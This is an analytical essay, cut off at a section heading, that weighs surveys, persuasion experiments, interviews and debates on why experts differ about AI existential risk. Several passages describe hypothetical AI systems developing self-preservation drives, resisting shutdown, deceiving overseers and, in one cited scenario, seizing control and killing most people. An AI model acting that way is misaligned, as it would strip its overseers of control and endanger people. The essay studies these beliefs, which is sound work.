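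Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it. The "controllable tool" group wanted powerful AI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms.

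The clusters are tendencies that Field identified from correlations between pairs of answers, and many people held views from both. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

People who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. The better people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated.

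That second link is weak. The correlation is −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so each measure accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (the square of −0.23). With so few respondents, the true correlation could easily be from about −0.05 to −0.40.

A handful of people may have produced much of this correlation. Only about 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, and the average scores Field reports for them are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. Their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Seven people who know all the terms and firmly reject the statement could create a correlation of roughly this size even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else. Most of the seven came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which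 also funded the study. They had chosen to work on the risk, so their concern may well have come before their knowledge of the vocabulary.

Field's abstract understates how familiar the other experts were with instrumental convergence. It reports that only 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In the survey's table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

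People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what the phrase means. Vocabulary is also an uncertain guide to competence, since 43% barely knew "empirical risk minimisation", a basic concept in machine learning theory. The survey measured who had read the literature on AI safety. It supports the claim that readers of that literature are more concerned, but not Field's suggestion that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

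### What happens when people read the arguments

A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their views change. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Each participant received one of four short readings at random: an essay by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a control, a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

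Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field thinks people may defend robust worldviews against new arguments. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the readings took less than five minutes.

Some of the written comments came from readers who understood the claim about rapid progress and thought it unsound. One compared the reading to Ray Kurzweil's books, which extrapolated from the growth of computing power to human-level intelligence. Another objected that trends do not predict the future, since by that logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length physics allows. So far, AI progress since then has favoured the people who extrapolated.

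Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes a much larger experiment conducted that year, when few people had heard of AI risk. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists, invited about 3,000 readers to take part. He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

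Concern about AI risk rose by an average of only half a point on a ten-point scale, and readers of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Among people who had known only a little about the subject, concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the average.

The way readers changed their minds fits the believers' account less well. People who follow an argument step by step should change their minds most about the steps they have just read about. The essays stressed different parts of the argument, but Alexander found little sign that any essay was better than the others at convincing readers of a particular step. He suggested that readers who became more worried in general may have raised their estimates for every step at once. The data were noisy, however, so the experiment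 could have missed a difference between the essays.

The essays also affected readers differently than new AI systems affected Hinton and Bengio. Readers' average rating of how likely human-level AI was by 2100 rose only from 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, while their rating of how likely a superintelligence was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. Perhaps essays can make the later steps of the argument more plausible, but people need to see a working system to believe the earlier ones.

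The experiment had two main weaknesses. Participants could usually tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and as one reader of the blog pointed out, some may have raised their ratings to please an author they liked. The participants were also unusual, since only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk and all of them read a blog whose author took the risk seriously.

### An evening at Harvard

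The Harvard event of March 2026 tested the arguments on people who had come to hear them in person. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience members asked questions afterward.

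About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up. The size of the change depended on how much they had known beforehand:

| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
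|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.

The believers' account predicts that newcomers would move most, as they did, because people who already know the arguments have little left to learn. But it also predicts that knowledgeable people would arrive more worried than newcomers, and they did not. Before the talk, there was no significant link between familiarity and estimates. After an hour of discussion there was a significant link, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with less knowledgeable people giving higher probabilities.

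Who chose to attend may explain why there was no link between knowledge and worry at the start. Someone who had barely heard of the argument and found it silly would probably not spend an evening on it, so the newcomers who came were unusually worried for newcomers. A well-read sceptic might still attend out of interest or to argue. Knowledge and worry could therefore be linked among people in general even though they weren't in this audience.

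There are also reasons to doubt the pattern in the table. The ten experts described themselves as experts, and only two of them changed their answer. The organisers asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, when people surprised by what they had heard may have concluded that they had known less than they thought. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt it was expected of them, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and was one of the study's two authors, so he had an interest in showing that the talk worked. Nobody followed up weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

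### Interviews with machine-learning researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who works on recruiting researchers to AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers who were more typical of the field than Alexander's readers or the Harvard audience. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to leading conferences. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers the first 11 conversations, Gates cold-emailed the researchers and paid them to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented two arguments to each of them: that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

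In each case, 55 researchers said at some point that the argument was valid. Of the 55 who accepted the first, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. This is good evidence for part of the believers' account, because these 30 found a central step of the argument convincing when they first met it, without having joined any community. Researchers who already knew about alignment were only somewhat more likely to accept the argument.

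Accepting these steps falls far short of expecting doom. Some of the researchers who disagreed thought that ordinary development would solve the problem or that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release. Others thought that people would not design a system's objective so badly. Specialists debate similar replies, and many of the researchers came up with theirs during a single conversation.

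In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for traits associated with accepting both arguments. Researchers who accepted both had higher h-indices on average. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of magnitude 0.37 among 67 people. If the arguments appealed mainly to people who could not judge them, we would expect the opposite results. But Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and some would look strong by chance. People at leading universities may also hear more about AI risk from colleagues.

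Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. The question did not specify a kind of effect, so a yes could mean greater respect for the subject or greater fear. There was also no control group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else.

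Gates found that expecting very capable AI to arrive was close to a prerequisite for concern, and that researchers who thought it never would almost never reported changing their minds. About a fifth of the interviewees held that view, most often because they could not see how the methods of 2022 would lead to such AI. Progress since then has made that view much harder to defend, so many researchers who dismissed the argument on those grounds in 2022 would now need a different reason.

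### The clearest version was the least popular

Technical people may also like some versions of the argument much better than others. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns describe a pilot study in which about 28 randomly chosen authors from leading conferences rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

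A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems can change in kind as they grow ranked first. A talk by Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, the subject of the six-premise argument described earlier, ranked last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. Gates and Burns thought both the talk and the essay were excellent, and noted that effective altruists liked them. The researchers wanted empirical evidence and to hear from people in their own field. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

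These results count against the believers' account. If technical people are concerned because they can follow the argument, a careful statement of it should do well with them, yet this one did worst. However, the study did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and people can dislike a text that worries them. Commenters on the study also pointed out that the most popular posts hardly argued for existential risk, so they were easier to agree with. The researchers reading the pieces could see who wrote them, and may have trusted the names they knew. The study does show that people can follow the argument without liking it, and that effective altruists and machine-learning researchers wanted different kinds of reasoning.

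### Sceptics who know the arguments

People who know the case well and still reject it are the hardest for the believers' account to explain. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied how such people argue. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular series of long conversations with scientists and technologists, and used a group of language models to break them down into conclusions and their premises. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, then compared the reasoning on the two sides and classified each point of disagreement.

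The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen and why, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, so telling either of them more about today's AI would not settle their disagreement. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, such as personal assistants that block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require complex, self-modifying software to run forever without a single serious fault.

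Podcast guests are mostly prominent people who have thought about the subject, so they reveal little about ordinary researchers who have never considered it. Koçak and colleagues also analysed what speakers said, which may not be why they hold their views. But the study does rule out ignorance as a general explanation for scepticism. So does the Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 people from the two extremes. Their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical one) came little closer together during the project.

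The 2022 forecasting tournament seems to go further, suggesting that people who understand both sides worry less. Participants made their own forecasts and predicted one another's. Among the experts, the fifth who predicted others' forecasts best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the fifth who did so worst put it at 32%. For superforecasters, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that the participants who plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best thought extinction less likely.

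That conclusion is doubtful because people often assume that others think much as they do. Most participants gave low probabilities of extinction, so someone who also gave a low one and guessed that everyone else agreed would score well without understanding anyone's argument. Someone who gave 32% and made the same assumption would score badly. Participants may therefore have scored well because their opinions were common.

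### Why familiarity cannot settle the question

Even a strong correlation between familiarity and concern would not show that learning the arguments causes worry. Among Alexander's readers the correlation was 0.47, about twice as strong as in Field's survey. Alexander thought an obvious reason was that people who think a subject matters are more likely to study it. That could explain the whole correlation even if reading about AI risk never changed anyone's mind.

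Something else could also produce both familiarity with the arguments and worry about AI. A student whose friends are effective altruists will pick up the vocabulary of alignment and may pick up the worry too, without either causing the other. The correlation could also arise because people who are unconvinced stop reading. Someone who reads two essays, finds them weak and stops there will later describe themselves as knowing little, while someone who finds the same essays convincing may read fifty more. A survey will then show that the well-read are worried, although both people began with the same information.

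The last of these possibilities also affects claims about who is right. In many fields, the people who know a doctrine best are those who already found it convincing, so their agreement with believers does not by itself show that believers are right. Most experts on astrology's methods, for example, probably believe in astrology. Sceptics who have read little have no better claim to authority, since they may have dismissed the argument before they understood it.

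An experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenters would recruit machine-learning researchers who had read little about AI risk, and pay them enough that nearly everyone invited agreed to take part. They would randomly assign participants to spend perhaps 20 hours studying the case for doom, that case together with the best objections, or an unrelated subject. Participants would estimate the risk before studying, immediately after and a year later. They would also be asked to explain the view they rejected well enough to satisfy people who held it, which would test understanding better than a list of terms.

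Such a study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). That is eight times as many people as read each text in Field's survey.

A rise in concern would still show only that the arguments persuade people, which bad arguments can also do. To test whether people respond to the quality of the reasoning, the researchers could give some of them a version with a deliberate mistake, such as a step that assumes what it is supposed to prove. If technical people believe the doom argument because they can follow it, the faulty version should persuade fewer of them than the original, and those who understand the subject best should be the least likely to accept it.

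## Does a particular style of reasoning make the arguments convincing?

Some critics think the AI doom argument appeals to technical people because of the way they reason about everything. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this complaint in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who worry about AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. In his view, they build "a chain of abstract reasoning" on very little and keep adding doubtful premises.

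Critics point to four habits of reasoning: trusting long theoretical arguments, reasoning from extreme cases, multiplying small probabilities by huge stakes, and acting on conclusions that sound strange. At least the first two are useful in mathematics and programming. A proof with forty valid steps is as sound as one with four, and programmers look for faults by giving a program the most extreme input it could receive. But every step in a forecast is uncertain, and the uncertainty accumulates over a long argument. If the critics are right, we should expect people concerned about AI to rely on long theoretical arguments more than equally able sceptics do, on other subjects as well as AI.

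Multiplying by the stakes explains less than the other habits. If a trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, so a person might devote a career to a danger they think very unlikely. This reasoning can explain why someone works on AI risk, but not why they think doom is likely, and people who put the risk at 25% don't need it to take the danger seriously.

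### When to distrust a convincing argument

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who tested persuasive essays on his readers in 2016, had earlier defended the habit of ignoring good arguments. His essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who couldn't find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that this would be a terrible skill for people to have. In the version he reposted on Slate Star Codex, he says he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person. Someone who believed every argument they couldn't refute would end up with the opinions of the last good debater they met.

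Alexander had been in that position when reading crank theories of ancient history. Each seemed convincing, but they contradicted one another, so his feeling of being convinced was a poor guide to the truth. By this reasoning, an engineer who can't find a flaw in the doom argument may still be right not to believe it. Clever people may find this kind of doubt harder than others do, because following arguments has usually served them well.

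However, someone who follows this policy and refuses to be argued into anything will miss a true warning if it arrives as an argument, before there is much evidence. A person can also be wary of clever arguments without being a sceptic about AI. For example, Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

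Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, applied a similar idea to AI in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said you can judge an argument from the inside, by examining its steps, or from the outside, by looking at who is making it and what they want you to do. If strangers in robes urge you to join their remote compound, he argued, you should stay away even if you can't refute their case. He also called AI risk a kind of string theory for programmers, fun to think about but impossible to test with current technology.

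He also objected to the substance of the arguments. One objection was that being much cleverer than another creature does not automatically give you power over it. His example was Stephen Hawking, who for all his intelligence could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier.

People who judge the argument from the outside, for example by its advocates' credentials, have more reason to take it seriously now than Cegłowski's audience had in 2016. Its best-known advocates were then a philosopher and a self-taught researcher, but they now include two pioneers of machine learning and staff at the companies building the most advanced systems. The comparison with string theory has also weakened, since engineers can test on working models whether an AI system resists shutdown or deceives its overseers. They still can't test the argument's last step, in which humanity permanently loses control.

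### Philosophy and engineering

Jacob Steinhardt, whose blog posts were the favourites in Gates and Burns's pilot study, contrasts an "engineering" approach to the dangers of AI with a "philosophy" approach. People who take the first look for problems in existing systems and ask which ones will get worse. People who take the second ask what a far more capable system would do, and are willing to use thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser, although no present system resembles it. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers regard philosophy as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety.

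Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side and came to think, largely for empirical reasons, that his colleagues underrated philosophy. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains that growth alone often gives AI systems abilities that nobody designed. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned many chess concepts at around the same time, about 32,000 steps into its training. If abilities can appear this suddenly, today's systems are an imperfect guide to future ones, and thought experiments can fill part of the gap. Steinhardt would use current AI systems and human beings as guides too.

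A reader of Steinhardt's post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* objected that all its evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and asked whether philosophers had predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that each approach had strengths and limits. He thought people in machine learning usually relied 95% on observation and 5% on philosophy, and he favoured something closer to an even split. This is a reason to consult thought experiments, but the reader's question about their track record is fair.

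Like frictionless surfaces in physics, extreme cases can show the direction of an effect but not its size in real conditions. The paperclip maximiser shows why a system with a single goal would resist shutdown. Thorstad and other critics focus on what the example leaves open, which is whether training will ever produce a system that pursues one goal so single-mindedly.

People can worry about AI risk without a taste for philosophy. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing what working systems could do, which is an engineer's reason. Steinhardt thought that the typical machine-learning researcher had almost no sympathy for the philosophy approach, yet the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. If Steinhardt was right, a philosophical style can't explain much of this moderate concern, though it could still help explain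 why some people put the chance at 25% or 50%.

### Six steps to doom or six steps to survival

Small differences in how people set up the problem can produce very different probabilities. Suppose that doom requires six things to happen, each with an 80% chance regardless of whether the others happen. The chance of all six happening is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Humanity survives if any one of them fails to happen, so its chance of surviving is about 74%.

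Now suppose that survival, rather than doom, requires six things. For instance, developers must notice the danger, solve alignment in time and persuade their rivals to use the solution. If each of the six again has an independent 80% chance, survival has a 26% chance and doom has 74%. Each step looks reassuring on its own, and the only change from before is that a failed step now leads to doom instead of survival.

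Both ways of thinking are common. Carlsmith lists six premises that must all hold for disaster to happen. Yampolskiy thinks safety requires every part of a system to work forever. People who think in these different ways could agree about many of the details and still disagree about doom, because they have different views of what happens by default.

An argument with many steps can still have a probable conclusion. Bensinger and colleagues argue from four main claims: AI can go far beyond human ability, it will pursue goals, those goals will probably be wrong, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. A critic needs to show that particular steps are weak, because the number of steps alone proves little.

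Whether the six conditions are independent matters as much as how they are framed. They may share a cause, such as how hard AI is to control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is very hard to control, in which case all six conditions for doom are certain to hold, and that otherwise each has an independent 60% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, the average of 100% and 60%. But the chance that all six hold is now 52%, the average of 100% and 4.7% (0.6 to the sixth power).

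| How the six conditions are related | Chance of doom if doom needs all six | Chance of doom if survival needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26% | 74% |
| Partly linked, as in the example | 52% | 48% |
| All six happen or none does | 80% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the framing that made doom unlikely makes it very likely, and vice versa. Conditions can also work against each other. For example, an early accident might frighten governments into acting, which would make a later step towards doom less likely, and the chance of all six could then fall well below 26%. Anyone who multiplies six probabilities without asking how they are connected could get a result that is too high or too low.

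Carlsmith deals with this by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, which makes multiplication valid whether or not the premises are independent. Such estimates are hard to make well. To judge whether people could stop an AI system that had begun to seize power, you have to imagine a world that has already built and released such a system, and people in that world may be more careless than people in ours. A chain also describes only one route to disaster. Two independent routes with a 26% chance each would give a 46% chance of at least one disaster.

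### Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical

The most direct evidence about reasoning styles comes from an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics worked together to find out exactly where they differed.

The organisers recruited the sceptics from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, choosing people who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. They first asked for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective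 altruism that also paid for the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The project therefore compared good forecasters with articulate members or allies of the AI risk community, and neither group was a random sample of its side.

Participants had eight weeks to read, argue online, make forecasts and talk in pairs by video. The organisers moderated about 35 calls, each an hour long. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

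Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. At the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4%) was still above the highest among the sceptics (2%).

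Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the gap between them. Disagreement over whether powerful AI was coming did not explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and the organisers collected about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A small reduction is logical because, as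 the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out in its summary of the project, two people who both thought a question was likely to bring them together would already be closer.

The two sides differed more about timing than about long-run risk. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including mass death and widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics thus expected humans to lose their dominant position eventually, but slowly enough to have centuries to adapt.

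The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics doubted such arguments were much use for predicting the future, but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds.

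This is what the critics' explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence that the style produced the belief. The organisers drew their conclusion from discussions and did not measure how much each participant trusted long arguments. They also don't know whether the difference would appear on other subjects, and list this as a question for future research. A reader of their summary commented that if concerned people trust such arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they like.

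Another reader suggested that the style of reasoning follows from the position. A sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while anyone who expects the future to break with the past needs a theory with several steps to explain why. If so, the same people might argue from precedent on a subject where precedent supported their view. Someone replied that this doesn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. The same person wondered whether training in academic philosophy might even protect people from being persuaded by such arguments, since philosophers see many plausible arguments fail to convince their colleagues.

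The two groups' summaries also reflected the difference between six steps to doom and six to survival. According to another comment on the summary, the concerned group began its account of its own position with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". The sceptics omitted this claim when they described the concerned group's position. They had apparently understood most of the case but had not noticed its assumption about what happens by default.

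People on both sides were concerned about enormous stakes. One sceptic said that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Another sceptic considered 1% a high risk.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would become more or less worried by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may defer to those around them, or may assume that important new evidence has appeared if colleagues whose judgement they trust change their minds. The organisers think the second explanation is more likely, but the project could not distinguish between the two. Under either explanation, many people's estimates depend partly on what others think.

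### What podcast guests disagree about

The collaboration involved a few carefully chosen people. Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied many more speakers, using episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. These speakers did not know that anyone would analyse their reasoning. The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, all but 16 of them clearly optimistic or pessimistic. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The figure for AI's effect on jobs was 37%, so the dispute over existential risk is unusually direct.

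The study then used language models to look for root disagreements, which are those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises about existential risk | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
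| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of root disagreements concern causes and forecasts, which agrees with the adversarial collaboration. The rest concern definitions. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for people. Optimists most often said that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Some added that AI, unlike animals, did not evolve and so would lack the drives that might lead it to harm us. Koçak and colleagues think the central dispute is whether AI is a designed object that its makers can predict, or something whose abilities and failures nobody can foresee.

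The study found only a small difference in how pessimists and optimists argued. Across all the AI topics in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully. Within a topic, the two sides also used a similar mix of facts, causes, forecasts and values.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that pessimists rely on long theories and optimists on facts. But counting premises treats a modest claim and an enormous leap as equal, and podcast speakers may simplify their reasoning. About three-quarters of the arguments also depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

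### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he thought formal debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He wrote that he admired Alexander and agreed with him about almost everything, including the value of rationality. But he stood by his view that most doom scenarios, including the paperclip maximiser, are "preposterous".

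Pinker first argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He thinks that people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a quantity that can increase from animals to humans to machines until it becomes omniscience. He also argued that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which limits what it can achieve by thinking.

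In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He admitted that this trend will level off eventually, but saw no good reason to think it would do so just below human ability. He also disputed the claim that intelligence is many separate skills, arguing that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, often without special training.

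Alexander then reviewed Pinker's past claims about AI. In 2022 the two had argued over language models that failed simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, and by his account Pinker did not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the time of the letter an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker had doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

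On this point, Pinker and Alexander reversed the roles critics usually give them. Pinker, who complains about abstract reasoning, argued from a general idea of what intelligence is, while Alexander, the rationalist, argued from what successive models could do. A neutral reader who preferred evidence to theory would have sided with Alexander, and events have supported him.

Alexander's trend supports only the early steps of the doom argument. More capable models need not have dangerous goals, and even a clever model would still need experiments, some of which take time. Pinker's long reply in November opened with the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, a much more speculative scenario that Alexander helped to write. In it, a superintelligence covers prairies and icecaps with factories, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Each added detail makes a story like this less likely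 to come true, though perhaps more convincing. But showing that one doom scenario is improbable doesn't show that doom is improbable, because it could happen in other ways.

In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the writer Hollis Robbins (2026) judges the contest in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who observes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated. Pinker dismisses Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". He also thinks that AI's dependence on chips and electricity made by people protects humanity, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Like most of the disagreements on the podcast, this one is about causes. It concerns how people and institutions will behave, which neither a theory of intelligence nor a graph of AI progress can settle.

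### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Concerned people answer the complaint that they rely on theory by pointing out that nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no base rate for what happens next. According to a reader of the institute's summary, both groups in the adversarial collaboration recognised that base rates are harder to use for unprecedented events.

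People can still compare superintelligence with other things, but the answer depends on the comparison. A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if an event has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is 1 in *n* + 2. If superintelligence follows 99 powerful technologies that did not end humanity, the rule gives about a 1% chance that it will. If only eight earlier technologies were powerful enough to count, the rule gives 10%. Someone who compares superintelligence to the arrival of humans among other large mammals will get a much higher figure. Choosing the comparison requires a theory of what AI is like, so sceptics who argue from precedent also rely on theory.

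Our past survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because any civilisation that examines its own history will find that it has never gone extinct, whether it was safe or just lucky. Near misses and the fate of other species are better evidence, because people are still alive to observe them.

The superforecasters' caution has already made their AI forecasts somewhat less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters, who usually rely on base rates, were further off. Their record also offers limited guidance on extinction by 2100, since the average question in one large forecasting project that tested superforecasters stayed open for only 214 days.

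The lack of a base rate removes one reason for putting the probability of doom at 0.1%, but it isn't a reason to put it at 50%. If there is no relevant experience to draw on, people on both sides should be less certain, and a concerned person who rejects base rates can't then treat their own chain of reasoning as a substitute for one.

The sceptics' request for real demonstrations is reasonable as long as the demonstrations come before anything irreversible. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, doubts that people will have the answers in time, and titled his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026). Sceptics expect smaller failures to give warning first. Whether someone thinks waiting for evidence is safe therefore depends on how gradually they expect AI to become dangerous,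 which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

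## Does the community attract people who were already inclined to worry?

The AI risk community attracts people who already lean towards its views, but many members changed their minds after joining. When Rethink Charity surveyed effective altruists in 2019, 41% chose the long-term future and existential risk as their top cause. Of these, 55% had changed cause since joining the movement. No study has followed people from before they joined until after they left, so nobody knows how much of the community's high p(doom) comes from selection.

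Selection can act on people or on arguments. People select themselves when they join a group, stay or leave, and organisations select them when they hire. People also select arguments when they choose which ones to look for, polish and pass on, and those who fear AI have more reason to choose arguments that it is dangerous. Selecting people changes a group's average opinion without changing anyone's mind, but selecting arguments can change the minds of fair-minded people, including some who never join, because they hear a better case for one side.

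### How believers can come to outnumber doubters

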